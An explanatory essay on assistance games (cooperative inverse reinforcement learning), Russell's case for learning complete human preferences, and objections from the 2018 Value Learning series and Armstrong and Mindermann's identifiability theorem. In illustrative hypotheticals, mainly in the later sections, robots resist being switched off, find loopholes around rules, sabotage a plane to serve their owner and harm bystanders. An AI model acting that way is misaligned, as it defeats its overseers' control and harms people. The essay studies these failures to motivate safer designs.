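# Assistance games and the attempt to infer complete human preferences after 2018

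## What is an assistance game, and what did its critics doubt in 2018?

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a machine that works for a person without knowing at first what the person wants. Both are judged by how well things go according to the person's preferences. Only the person knows those preferences, so the machine has to infer them, mostly from what the person does. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley introduced the model in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), and much of the literature still uses that name, often shortened to CIRL.

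The assistance game addresses an old worry about machines that pursue a fixed goal, which is that people often specify the goal badly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues repeat a textbook example in which a vacuum robot is rewarded for each bit of dirt it cleans up, so its best plan is to dump the dirt out and clean it up again. An owner can switch off a weak machine with a bad goal, but Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and one of the 2016 paper's four authors, argued in *Human Compatible* (2019) that a very capable machine would resist being switched off. He concluded that engineers should stop building machines around fixed goals and instead build machines that learn people's preferences, in a very broad sense of the word. Between the paper and the book, several researchers in AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems do what people want) gave reasons to doubt that a machine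 could learn such broad preferences from behaviour.

### Reading preferences off behaviour

Russell explains what he means by preferences with a thought experiment. You watch two films, each showing in full detail a life you might lead, and then say which life you prefer, or that you do not mind. A person's complete preferences are the ranking that such comparisons would give over all possible futures, covering everything the person might care about, however distant. Russell imagines a separate model for each of the billions of people alive, and does not propose to install one ideal set of values. He concedes that complete preferences are an idealisation, since people are not born with their adult preferences and keep changing them.

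To calculate with preferences, researchers usually represent them as a reward function, a rule that assigns each situation or action a number for how good it is. Reinforcement learning, a standard method of training machines, starts from a reward function and searches for behaviour that scores well. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers the reward function from observed behaviour. Russell traces his interest in IRL to 1997, when he and two colleagues wanted to train a simulated insect to move like a real one and realised that they had the behaviour but did not know what reward to use.

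In his everyday example, Robbie the robot is trying to learn how much Harriet, a human, prefers an aisle seat on an aeroplane to a window seat. The airline gives her a window seat, and she accepts it without looking at the seat map. Robbie infers that she probably does not care much about the aisle.

How strongly Robbie should infer this depends on how reliably Harriet acts on her preferences. Most IRL work allows for some noise, commonly by assuming Boltzmann rationality, in which a person chooses each option with probability proportional to exp(β × value). The parameter β sets how reliable the person is. At β = 0 her choices are random, and as β grows she chooses the best option almost every time. Suppose β = 1 and Robbie starts with two equally likely hypotheses, that Harriet is indifferent or that an aisle seat is worth 2 units more to her than a window seat. She would choose the window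 seat half the time if she were indifferent, but only about 12% of the time if she preferred the aisle. After she chooses a window seat once, Bayes' rule raises the probability that she is indifferent from 50% to 81%. A second window seat raises it to 95%.

The seat data alone do not justify this inference. In Russell's example, Robbie also assumes that Harriet noticed which seat she had and was not in a hurry. If Harriet loved the aisle but was in a hurry, she would leave the same record. Any such method needs a human model, which is an assumption about how preferences turn into behaviour. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* lists Boltzmann rationality among the three most common models and notes that real people are much more complicated than any of them. Most of the later dispute is about the choice of human model.

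### The game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues saw two faults in using plain IRL to make a machine helpful. First, a robot that watches someone's morning routine and copies the reward function it infers will try to get coffee for itself. This is easy to repair by making the robot's objective the human's reward, so that the robot succeeds when the human gets coffee. The deeper fault is that IRL assumes the person acts alone and efficiently, as if nobody were watching. A person who knows that a robot is learning from her will behave differently. She will explain, exaggerate, or point out where the spare coffee is, and plain IRL cannot interpret this behavior correctly.

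So they modelled both parties as players. An assistance game consists of

- a set S of states of the world;
- a set Aᴴ of actions for the human and a set Aᴿ for the machine;
- a transition rule T, giving the probability of each next state once both have acted;
- a set Θ of possible preferences, each written as a parameter θ, and a reward function R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) that both players receive;
- a probability distribution P₀ over the starting state and θ;
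- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which sets how much later rewards count.

The game starts with a randomly drawn state and value of θ. Only the human sees θ, but both players know P₀, the distribution it was drawn from. At each step, both see the current state, act, see each other's action, and receive the same reward. The machine uses P₀ as its prior (its probabilities before any evidence) and revises those probabilities after each human action. The human has reason to teach and the machine to learn without being told to, because both gain when the machine's guess about θ improves.

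Games in which two cooperating players each hold private information are generally extremely hard to solve. An assistance game is easier because θ is the only private information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that at least one optimal pair of strategies depends only on the current state and the machine's current belief about θ. They also reduce the search for that pair to a problem with a single decision-maker. They acknowledge that this reduction assumes the human and machine agreed on their strategies beforehand, which they call "clearly infeasible in reality".

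In *Human Compatible*, Russell restates the idea as three principles, meant to guide researchers rather than to serve as laws for machines. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as far as possible, it is initially uncertain what they are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. In the game, these correspond to the shared reward R, the prior over the hidden θ, and the belief update after each human action aᴴ. Russell also expects uncertainty about preferences to give a machine a reason to let people switch it off, a claim that has its own literature and critics.

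Uncertainty has this kind of effect only while more evidence can arrive. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, a later essay by Russell, grants that if a machine can learn nothing more, it may as well average over its hypotheses and pursue the average as a definite objective. His design differs from the ordinary kind in that information about preferences keeps flowing from people to machines while the machines are running.

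### Paperclips and staples

Russell's first worked example takes its numbers from the 2016 paper. Harriet values a paperclip at some amount between 0 and 100 cents, and a staple at 100 cents minus that amount. Robbie initially considers every amount equally likely. Harriet moves first and makes two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. Robbie sees her choice and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Harriet and Robbie receive the same payoff, which is the total value of everything they both make.

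Harriet's best move depends on what Robbie will learn from it, which in turn depends on how she chooses her moves. Game theorists handle this by looking for an equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player gains by changing only their own. Russell finds one by guessing a strategy for Harriet, working out Robbie's best reply, then Harriet's best reply to that, and so on until neither strategy changes.

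If Harriet ignores Robbie, she makes two of whichever item she values more, and one of each only if she values them exactly equally. When Robbie sees her make two paperclips, he concludes that a paperclip is worth between 50 and 100 cents to her, 75 on average. He then makes 90 paperclips, worth $67.50 in expectation, rather than 50 of each item, worth $50. By the same reasoning, if she makes two staples, he makes 90 staples. If she makes one of each, he concludes that both items are worth 50 cents and makes 50 of each, since 90 of either would be worth only $45.

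Suppose Harriet takes those replies into account. Let v be the value of a paperclip in dollars, so that a staple is worth 1 − v. If she makes two staples, she and Robbie produce 92 staples between them, worth 92(1 − v). If she makes one of each, they produce 51 of each, worth $51 whatever v is. The two are equal when v = 41/92, or about 44.6 cents. The same calculation for two paperclips gives v = 51/92, or about 55.4 cents. So Harriet should make one of each whenever a paperclip is worth between 44.6 and 55.4 cents to her, not only when it is worth exactly 50.

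Robbie then reconsiders, and finds no reason to change:

| Harriet makes | Robbie's average estimate of a paperclip | 90 paperclips | 50 of each | 90 staples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| two staples | 22.3¢ | $20.05 | $50.00 | $69.95 |
| one of each | 50¢ | $45.00 | $50.00 | $45.00 |
| two paperclips | 77.7¢ | $69.95 | $50.00 | $20.05 |

His best reply in each row is the one he was already giving, so the process stops.

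If Harriet values paperclips at 45 cents each, she would make two staples when alone, worth $1.10 to her. With Robbie watching, she makes one of each, worth $1.00. She gives up 10 cents to show him that she is nearly indifferent between the two, and he responds by making goods worth $50 to her. If she had made two staples, he would have made 90 staples, worth $49.50.

Robbie never learns that Harriet values a paperclip at 45 cents, and he does not need to. If he knew her values fully, he would make 50 of each item whenever a paperclip was worth between 44.4 and 55.6 cents to her, and 90 of the item she valued more otherwise. For almost every preference she might have, he therefore only needs to know which of these three ranges it falls in. Russell writes that Robbie acts just as he would if he knew her preferences exactly, which is right except in two ranges about an eighth of a cent wide,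 near 44.5 and 55.5 cents. There Harriet does slightly better by making two of her favourite item, and Robbie responds by making 90 of the same item, at a cost of 11 cents at most.

Russell also says, incorrectly, that this equilibrium is the only one. Suppose the code were reversed, so that Harriet made two paperclips to ask for staples and two staples to ask for paperclips, and Robbie read it that way. The pair would earn up to $2 less than with the natural code, but either would do worse by changing strategy alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues were more careful, calling the natural solution the optimal equilibrium and leaving the problem of coordination to future work. The problem matters more with real people, because a machine that expects one code from a person who uses another will draw confident but wrong conclusions.

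The 2016 paper also tested the value of teaching in a simulation. A simulated human steered a robot around a grid whose squares had different rewards, and the robot then had to act by itself from a random starting point. Across 500 randomly drawn reward functions, the robot did better after demonstrations designed to inform it than after expert ones. The expert headed straight for the best square and stayed there, so the robot learned little besides that square's location. The robot learned best when its model treated the human as moderately reliable, and worse when it treated the human as either random or perfect. Because the human was an algorithm, the experiment measured what people could gain by teaching but didn't test whether they teach this way.

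### The series on value learning

Θ is small in all these examples, and in the paperclip game it is a single number. But the definition doesn't limit its size, and Russell's films about possible lives would need a Θ containing every ranking of futures that a person might hold. The critics of 2018 had doubts about targets that large.

The critics made their case in *Value Learning*, a series of essays that Rohin Shah edited for the AI Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion of the field, from late 2018 to February 2019. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* lists him in August 2019 as a doctoral student at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Russell founded. Shah wrote the connecting essays and reposted older ones by Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and the machine-learning researchers Jacob Steinhardt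 and Owain Evans.

Ambitious value learning, as Shah (2018) described it in *What is ambitious value learning?*, aims to learn a utility function (here, a reward function that may depend on the whole course of events) that captures what people care about well enough for a machine maximising it to do better for them than they could do themselves. Garriga Alonso (2019), in *Ambitious Value Learning*, an announcement for a Cambridge reading group, called it the "traditional" research agenda of AI safety. Narrow value learning aims to learn what a person wants within a limited domain or task. Christiano's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning* gives examples of both. An ambitious machine could go on pursuing your goals after your death or, if humanity vanished, rebuild the civilisation people would have wanted, while a narrow one learns that you are trying to schedule an appointment.

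The narrow and ambitious approaches differ by degree. Shah ranked narrow systems by the range of situations they can handle, from learning what food someone likes to learning a person's life goals and helping to achieve them. A system that behaved well in every possible situation would count as ambitious. According to Shah, most existing IRL research was narrow and aimed to match a demonstrator rather than surpass one.

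To keep practical difficulties out of the way, Shah allowed the ambitious learner unlimited computing power and unlimited data. Researchers could even place a simulated person in any situation at all, with false memories to match, and record what the person did. The main objections in the series are these:

- Christiano argued that to do better than people a machine must know which parts of their behaviour are mistakes, and that even a complete table of what a person would do in every circumstance does not mark the mistakes.
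- Armstrong, in *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, argued that behaviour fits any values one likes, depending on how rational one assumes the person to be, a claim that he and a co-author also proved as a theorem.
- Steinhardt and Evans warned that a model can predict what people do very well and still be wrong about the hidden values it infers.
- Shah added that in situations nobody has faced before, people may not yet have the standards by which they would judge the outcome, so a function learned today has to extrapolate without their guidance.

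These objections are strong because they do not depend on a shortage of data. Christiano nonetheless called learning from users "a particularly promising angle" on AI safety. He thought simple models of error were good enough for driving from one place to another, but doubted they would be adequate for designing a city or running a company, where the consequences extend beyond any simple domain.

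In the comments on Shah's opening essay, Wei Dai raised the further doubt that placing a person in many simulated lives might never yield one consistent utility function, because different experiences would lead the person to different values. Shah, who did not plan to address this in the series, replied that anyone who thinks different experiences make a different person with different values has good reason to give up on finding a true utility function by any method. He still thought that such a function could exist in principle, because one could rank every possible course of action, take the best, and find a function that it maximises. Another commenter found this no clearer than what it was supposed to explain, because "best" already assumes a standard. Dai suggested asking people how they want to live while they work out their values, and learning the rest only from the lives they would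 choose. Shah objected that this too rests on an assumption about where people are and are not mistaken. He allowed that even if the assumption were false, the inferred function could still be close enough to the truth for the future to go very well, though the discussion did not settle how close it would need to be.

The second part of *Value Learning* asked whether anyone needs the full utility function, and Shah disputed a familiar argument that they do. According to that argument, people must not be able to exploit a machine much cleverer than they are, and anything unexploitable behaves as if it maximised some utility function. Maximising a slightly wrong function hard enough ends in disaster, so designers must get the function right, since it is the only thing they can still influence. Shah thought the step from being unexploitable to maximising a utility function was empty, because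 any behaviour maximises some utility function. Before calculators existed, one would have looked highly intelligent, yet it is not dangerous, and treating it as a maximiser of correct answers gives bad predictions about what happens when someone hits it with a hammer. He thought machines might well come to pursue goals of their own, but only because people built them that way, and people could build something else.

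The series advised researchers to look beyond ambitious value learning and suggested several alternatives: machines that try to do what people want and accept correction, machines that follow human norms while carrying out a task, collections of limited AI services that check one another, and narrow value learning for particular domains. Whatever the design, Shah wanted people to keep supplying feedback and designers to state their assumptions about how to interpret it. He thought the obvious version of ambitious value learning faced obstacles that might be insurmountable, but he did not claim to have proved the project impossible, since a different formulation or some built-in assumptions about people might get round them.

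Shah did not reject assistance games either. The third part of the series, on narrow value learning, includes essays on reward uncertainty and on interaction between people and machines, the main components of the 2016 model. When *Human Compatible* appeared, Shah reviewed it in his newsletter and agreed with much of it, especially the shift from machines that pursue their own objectives to machines that pursue ours. His reservation was about the third principle, because a model connecting preferences to behaviour "sounds extremely hard to get completely right". The model might not have to be completely right if a machine's uncertainty lets people correct its errors as they come up, but it was not obvious to him that this would be enough.

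## What do the identifiability results prove?

Armstrong's objection is the only one in *Value Learning* that comes with a theorem. It concerns identifiability, which is whether unlimited data of a given kind would single out the true reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann argued in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) that unlimited data about a person's behaviour would not identify it. They presented the paper in 2018 at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. They proved some of their claims and argued informally for others, so how much the paper rules out depends on which claims they proved.

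### Three kinds of ambiguity

IRL researchers already knew two ways behaviour can fail to determine a reward function. Suppose Harriet always picks tea over coffee, and Robbie assumes that she chooses well. He can't tell whether tea is worth 2 to her and coffee 1, or tea 20 and coffee 10. This ambiguity is harmless, because multiplying all her rewards by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, doesn't change her ranking.

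Robbie may also have seen too little to tell what Harriet prefers. If she always chooses the tea, but it always stands nearer to her than the coffee, she may like tea or just dislike reaching. Robbie can find out by swapping the pots and watching again. In general, an observer can remove this kind of ambiguity by seeing a rational person's optimal behaviour in a wide enough range of environments.

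In both cases Robbie assumes that Harriet acts well on her preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann dropped that assumption and found an ambiguity that observing her does not resolve.

### Planner and reward

The identifiability results model a person as a reward function R, with values between −1 and 1, and a planner p, the process that turns R into behaviour, errors included. Applying p to R gives a policy, p(R) = π, which is a rule for what the person does in every situation. A pair (p, R) is compatible with a person if it produces her actual policy.

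They give the machine a complete description of the person's policy and of how her environment works, so that the difficulty of learning these doesn't affect the problem. Observing her further wouldn't help, because the machine can already predict everything she will do. It only has to identify the correct pair among the compatible ones.

Theorem 1 of the paper states that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p with p(R) = π. The proof takes one line: let p be the planner that produces π whatever the reward function is. Armstrong and Mindermann call it trivial. So no amount of observing Harriet's behaviour lets Robbie rule out any reward function.

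Three compatible pairs matter most in the rest of the paper, which calls them degenerate. For Harriet and her tea they come out like this:

| Reading | How Harriet chooses | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | What Robbie should bring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rational | the drink with the higher reward | 1 | 0 | tea |
| anti-rational | the drink with the lower reward | −1 | 0 | coffee |
| indifferent | tea, whatever the rewards | 0 | 0 | either |

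Every reading predicts that Harriet will drink tea for the rest of her life, so watching her for longer can't distinguish between them. Asking her doesn't help either, because a policy covers what people say as well as what they do. On the anti-rational reading, she tells Robbie that she likes tea because that answer serves her worst.

In the aeroplane example, a single choice of a window seat raised Robbie's probability from 50% to 81%. Here, compatible pairs all give the same probability to whatever Harriet does, so Bayes' rule leaves the odds between them the same as in his prior. If he starts with the rational and anti-rational readings equally likely and considers no others, they are still equally likely after a thousand cups, and his average estimate of what tea is worth to her is still 0.

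The Boltzmann formula contains the same ambiguity. It depends only on the product β × value, so reversing both signs changes nothing. Someone with β = 1 who values tea at 2 and coffee at 0 behaves just like someone with β = −1 who values tea at −2 and coffee at 0. Researchers exclude the second person by assuming that β is positive. This assumption is very reasonable for people, but no record of choices could establish it. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's point that we can't derive what ought to be from what is without a further premise.

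### How much a wrong guess can cost

A machine's regret is the difference between the best result it could have achieved and the result it did achieve, both measured by the person's true reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann use a bound that Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 for machines that receive corrupted rewards. Whatever the machine does, there is some reward function on which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible.

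Pairing a reward function with its negative shows why. When the function is the one with the largest gap between the best and worst behaviour, whatever the machine gains on it is lost on the negative. The machine's regrets on the two add up to that gap, so at least one of them must be at least half of it. Suppose tea might be worth 1 to Harriet and coffee −1, or the other way round. If Robbie always brings tea, he risks the largest possible regret, which is 2. Tossing a coin gives him an expected regret of 1 in either case, which is the lowest he can guarantee.

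The bound is a worst case over every possible reward function, so it does not show how likely the worst case is. It does not apply to a machine that starts with a well-founded assumption that people mostly choose what they like.

### Why simplicity does not settle it

Computer scientists call results of this type No Free Lunch theorems, and they usually cause few problems in practice. Infinitely many curves pass through any set of points, but scientists still make good predictions because they prefer simple curves. One might similarly hope that the simplest pair compatible with Harriet's behaviour would contain her real tastes and weaknesses. In *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, Armstrong wrote that he had initially thought simplicity might help.

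The paper measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a given object. Running the planner of any compatible pair on its reward function yields the policy and takes very little extra code, so no compatible pair can be much shorter than the policy. Given the policy π, the degenerate pairs also take very little extra code to write. The indifferent pair has a planner that follows π whatever the reward is, and a reward of zero everywhere. The rational pair has a reward of 1 for doing what π does and 0 for anything else, and a planner that picks the action with the highest reward. So all three degenerate pairs are close to the shortest that any compatible pair could be.

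One can also reverse any pair. Let −p be the planner that treats each reward function as p treats its negative. Then −p with −R behaves exactly as p does with R, because the two minus signs cancel. The true pair (p, R) therefore has a counterpart (−p, −R), of about the same length, in which the person wants the opposite of what she actually wants.

"Close" and "about the same length" depend on the programming language. One could invent a language in which the true pair is the single symbol 0 and every other pair is enormously long. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore first state these results for "reasonable" languages and call them semi-formal. They then define a reasonable language as one in which the conversions never add more than some constant c to the length, and prove the results using that definition. They leave the choice of c to intuition. They also claim that the pair people would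 endorse is longer than the degenerate ones, but they could support this only informally.

| Claim | Status in the paper |
|---|---|
| Any reward function fits any policy, given a suitable planner | proved |
| Some reward function gives at least half the maximum regret | proved in earlier work |
| The degenerate pairs are among the simplest compatible pairs | semi-formal, then proved for languages with a small enough c |
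| The negated pair is about as simple as the original | semi-formal, then proved for languages with a small enough c |
| The pair that people would endorse is not among the simplest | conjecture, with "mostly qualitative" arguments |

Changing the measure of simplicity does not help much. If the measure counts running time as well as length, the indifferent pair still does well, because running it takes no longer than running the policy. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that the other two degenerate pairs also do well if planners can read the reward function's code. Requiring only the planner or only the reward function to be simple does not help either, since each degenerate pair already has one of the two in its simplest form. Requiring the planner and reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but one could get around this by dividing the possible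 situations into two groups and using the indifferent pair in one group and the rational pair in the other.

The conjecture rests on how much detail a believable account of human error needs. In one experiment, people's willingness to pay for goods shifted with the last digits of their social security numbers. A machine's account of this bias, called anchoring, has to include how strong it is in each situation and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. In another experiment, participants gave different answers about which choice in a standard puzzle was rational, and some changed their minds when the experimenters argued with them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that any particular way of dividing behaviour into preferences and errors involves many choices that the behaviour itself doesn't determine. Finally, they argue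 that philosophers and economists have looked for a simple rule for making this division and have not found one.

### Kokotajlo's objection

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecasting researcher, objected that these arguments do not support the conjecture. Everything that Armstrong and Mindermann proved would still hold if the true pair were the shortest way to generate Harriet's behaviour. In that case, the shortest way to write "do π whatever the reward is" would be to write out the true pair, run it to get π, and add a few symbols. The degenerate pairs would then be slightly longer than the true one, so a search for the simplest pair would find the true one first.

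Kokotajlo thought that none of the three informal arguments excluded this. An account of human error can be complicated and still be the simplest one available. Every way of generating a policy contains more information than the policy alone, so the extra information in the true pair does not make it longer than its rivals. The long history of failure does not settle the question, because physicists have not finished finding the laws of nature either. He also thought that the argument would work just as well against Occam's razor in physics, where one can explain everything with empty initial conditions and a single law that lists whatever happens.

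Armstrong agreed that the claim about the degenerate pairs had much stronger formal support than the claim about the true one. He defended the second claim by arguing that the true pair contains more information. It determines how far Harriet falls short of her own best choice in every situation, while the degenerate pairs give the same shortfall everywhere. The true pair must therefore be more complex, because it contains a large table of errors as well as the policy. Kokotajlo replied that this assumes the point at issue, since the table might follow from the shortest program for the policy. Armstrong accepted that it might, but said it would have to follow in some simple way, and he counted the failure to find one as evidence against it.

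Kokotajlo's objection succeeds against the conjecture, which remains unproved. But the paper's main conclusion can hold without the conjecture, because even if the true pair is the simplest of all, the negated pair, which has the opposite reward, is nearly as simple. Armstrong made this point in the exchange. Kokotajlo replied that one can add a pair of cancelling reversals to any theory, so if this made Occam's razor fail here, it would make it fail everywhere. Armstrong answered that the razor does work elsewhere, and that this shows preferences are different.

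Two physical theories that differ only by cancelling reversals make the same predictions, so a physicist rarely needs to choose between them. Robbie has to choose, because he should bring tea under one pair and coffee under the other. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit halves the probability of a hypothesis, so the twin would be about a thousand times less likely if it were ten bits longer. But the twin's two minus signs don't make it inherently longer, because which pair carries them depends on how one writes the pairs. For example, a program that minimises a cost need not be longer than one that maximises a reward.

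Kokotajlo himself suspected that Occam's razor was not enough. He expected the simplest account of a brain to have many parts rather than two, so people would still have to argue about which parts a machine should serve and which it should improve on.

### Errors, and wrong models of errors

Christiano reached a similar conclusion without this formalism. He thought that finding any reasonable approximation to what a person wants was a wide-open problem, even given the complete table of the person's behaviour and unlimited computing power. He called this the easy goal inference problem. He required only an approximation, which is less than Armstrong and Mindermann asked for.

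Christiano's reason was that engineers usually improve a model of human behaviour by making it more accurate, but accuracy does not show which parts of a person's behaviour are errors. Even a perfectly accurate model would only let a machine imitate the person. He doubted that a model of human error would be any easier to write than a complete model of human behaviour. He also did not expect it to help to ask what the human brain optimises, since the most likely answer is reproductive success. He thought cognitive science might one day solve the problem, but was more likely to show that the question was badly posed.

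Researchers can respond to unidentifiability by assuming a model of human error. Steinhardt and Evans note that a wrong model causes a separate problem. When a reward function is unidentifiable, several candidates fit the evidence equally well, whereas a wrong human model can lead a machine to assign high probability to a single incorrect candidate.

Their main example is a simulation of IRL applied to Alice, who has nine days to do a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and does it on the last. The work has a disutility of 1 unit for her, and the model has to infer how much she values finishing it. A rational person would do the task on the first day or never. A model that assumes Alice is rational, apart from some random noise, therefore infers with high confidence after six days of delay that the task isn't worth the effort to her. When she finally does it, the model attributes her whole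 record to noise, and its estimate returns to roughly where it started, even though she cared about the task. A second model allows for the possibility that Alice gives too much weight to immediate effort, as procrastinators do, and it never infers with high confidence that she doesn't care.

A machine can predict a person's behaviour well and still be wrong about her preferences. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A machine that infers she enjoys boring tasks predicts her correctly 99% of the time. A machine that correctly infers she is working towards a goal can easily do worse if it has some detail of her plan wrong. The first machine's error shows only when circumstances change. If a short cut to the goal opens up, it will predict that she ignores it and carries on with the boring work.

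More varied data would help in that case, but not in the case of Bob the smoker. Bob would keep smoking even if a treatment that always worked were available, perhaps because he is in denial about the risks or is sure he would start again. The theory that he values smoking predicts his behaviour well across a wide range of imagined situations, but people who know something about addiction may still reject it. Steinhardt and Evans concluded that standard IRL would miss his true values even with unlimited data from such situations. Bob's case is a realistic version of Harriet and her tea, in which it is not absurd to think that he acts against his own preferences.

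### How much must one assume?

People judge each other's preferences and mistakes, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation, and call these normative assumptions. In *Normative assumptions: regret*, Armstrong defines a normative assumption as one that distinguishes between two planner-reward pairs that lead to the same policy. For example, "Harriet is better than chance at getting what she wants" is a normative assumption because it excludes the anti-rational reading.

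In a long exchange under *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, Armstrong and a commenter debated whether a few such assumptions would be enough. The commenter said that he had used a knife that morning to make a sandwich rather than stab himself, which seemed to him enough to rule out the anti-rational and indifferent readings. He thought that a handful of such obvious constraints would rule out most of the harmful reward functions, so the theorem was a weak argument against IRL. Armstrong replied that any particular reading is easy to exclude, but many others that are simpler than the true one remain, and anyone who keeps excluding them will end up writing the true reward function by hand. Neither could show how many constraints it would take. Armstrong added that he did not want to abandon IRL and was looking for a way around the impossibility result he had found.

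Examining how a person makes decisions might get around this problem. In the paper's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls his bet, either to win his money or to flatter him by letting him win. If her decision procedure works out the odds from the cards and calls when she expects to win, she seems to want the money. If it reads Bob's confidence and calls when she expects to lose, she seems to want to flatter him. An observer could use the procedure to distinguish these motives even though the action is the same, but only by knowing what the procedure's parts represent. Armstrong returned to this problem in a July 2020 talk. He drew a diagram of an agent whose knowledge and preferences together lead to action, then erased the labels. The diagram would fit just as well if the labels "knowledge" and "preferences" were put back the other way round.

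Psychologists have already described a great many human biases, but a machine can't use their work until it has enough assumptions to interpret statements about what is and isn't a bias. In the same talk, Armstrong hoped that the machine would not need very many of these assumptions, and guessed that perhaps the first 2% of the work would be the hardest and the remaining 98% easy. He had not tested this, and said he was about to begin experiments with someone at DeepMind.

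Armstrong put the same idea more compactly in *Preferences and biases, the information argument*. A person's biases and preferences together contain more information than her behaviour does, so the rest has to come from somewhere else. He suggested that if a machine already understood human concepts, it might be enough to point it to a collection of psychology research and tell it to treat that as roughly true. When a reader asked whether this would yield the right assumptions, Armstrong said no, but he expected it to come much closer than other approaches and thought it might be refined further. The information argument doesn't establish how much extra information the machine would need, which is the same gap Kokotajlo found in the paper.

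The theorem rules out inferring preferences from behaviour alone, with no assumptions about how people plan, but it doesn't rule out inference from behaviour plus assumptions, which is how all practical IRL works. Shah's *Future directions for ambitious value learning* (2018) lists several kinds of assumption that researchers were already trying, including specifying a particular bias in advance and having the machine learn the biases and the reward function together from a weaker starting assumption. Shah also suggested assuming that what people say and what they do should mostly agree, with rules for the cases where they don't. Later theorems, such as those in Skalse and Abate's *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, deal with how wrong a model of the human can be before the inference fails.

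The theorem also gives no reason to prefer narrow value learning to ambitious value learning. It applies in full even to Harriet's choice between two drinks, which is about as narrow as a problem can be. The narrow case is easier because a crude assumption, that she usually picks the drink she likes, is probably close to the truth at breakfast. The case against inferring complete preferences therefore depends on Christiano's doubt that anyone can write an adequate model of human error for decisions as large as the design of a city, and on Steinhardt and Evans's warning about what happens when the model is wrong. No theorem settles these claims, which are about people and the models that researchers can build.

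## Why did Russell and his colleagues keep complete preferences as the target?

Russell kept complete preferences as the target because he thought a machine would sacrifice things its objective left out. In one of his examples, a household robot is looking after hungry children while their parent works late. The fridge is empty, and the robot notices the cat. It has information about the cat's nutritional value but none about its sentimental value, so it cooks the cat. Feeding the children was a sensible objective, but it covered only part of what the parent cared about. Russell expects that one such story would put the domestic-robot industry out of business, so firms have a commercial reason to learn what their customers want.

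Russell sees the same fault in the algorithms that select social media content, which companies typically design to maximise clicks. An algorithm can get more clicks by making its users more predictable, and he thinks people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable. In the book he counts a resurgence of fascism among the consequences, but in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* he writes more cautiously that the effect "may be contributing" to polarisation.

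A machine usually needs to know more than the preferences that bear directly on its task, because carrying out the task nearly always changes something else. Russell considers reading "Fetch me a cup of coffee!" as meaning only that Harriet prefers coffee to no coffee, all other things being equal. Robbie can act on that without knowing anything else she wants, as long as he changes nothing else. But if the coffee costs money, he needs to know how she weighs coffee against money, and if it is far away, how she weighs it against waiting. Russell imagines a robot that ignores all this when a desert petrol station has no coffee. It travels to a town two hundred miles away and returns ten days later with the dried-up remains of a cup of coffee.

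So even a small errand involves preferences from outside its own domain. This is a good argument for a broad target, but it does not by itself require a ranking of whole futures. A coffee robot could manage with rough trade-offs between coffee, money and time, which a narrow learner might well learn. The argument gets stronger as the machine's actions have wider effects.

### The loophole principle

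Another option is to keep the simple objective and forbid the bad ways of achieving it. The logician Moshe Vardi proposed telling the robot to fetch the coffee without disabling its off-switch. Russell answers that the robot could obey this instruction and still surround the switch with a moat full of piranhas. He compares the problem to tax law, which governments have been trying to write without loopholes for thousands of years. His more general loophole principle is that if a sufficiently intelligent machine has an incentive to bring something about, people will generally be unable to write rules that stop it from doing that or something equivalent. The best cure for tax avoidance is a taxpayer who wants to pay, and Russell similarly wants machines whose own objective gives them no reason to look for a way round the rules.

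Russell applies the principle again to Robbie, a robot that is loyal only to its owner, Harriet. She has a meeting with the secretary-general on the evening of her anniversary dinner, so Robbie arranges a computer malfunction that delays the secretary-general's plane. Lawmakers could make Harriet liable for whatever Robbie does, as many places make owners liable for dog bites. Russell thinks Robbie would then delay planes in ways nobody could detect. Even if Robbie broke no laws, he would push into queues and walk past a heart-attack victim to stop Harriet's ice cream from melting. Legislators would have to pass hundreds of new laws a day to keep up.

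Russell supports the loophole principle with examples but does not prove it. The principle also applies only where a machine has a strong incentive to get round the rule. Several of the alternatives in *Value Learning*, such as machines that follow norms and collections of limited services, are meant to avoid creating that incentive. The principle is therefore a strong objection to adding prohibitions to a powerful machine with a fixed goal, but a weaker one to narrow value learning.

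Rohin Shah, in his review of the book, doubted that laws would fail as badly as Russell feared. He agreed that they might if one person suddenly had a superintelligent machine. But he thought that if everybody had one, people might keep penalising each other for breaking norms, much as they do now. The outcome would depend on whether the machines made violations easier to commit or easier to detect.

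### Predicting preferences without adopting them

Russell argues that a machine needs no correct values of its own, because its job is to predict what other people prefer. This is his reply to people who often tell him that cultures and individuals differ too much for any machine to have the correct values. A robot in a vegetarian household learns not to cook meat there, but it will cook meat for the neighbours if they borrow it for a dinner party. A robot that watches a poorly paid official take bribes to send his children to university learns that he badly wants them to be educated, not that it should take bribes itself. It then looks for ways to help him that do not hurt anyone else.

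Russell also doesn't think that billions of separate models are too many, because machines can share what they learn and people have a lot in common. A robot sold in Berkeley might start with broad assumptions about American households, observe some members of the local Green Party, and then predict that the next member will recycle. It can revise that prediction if this person's behavior suggests otherwise.

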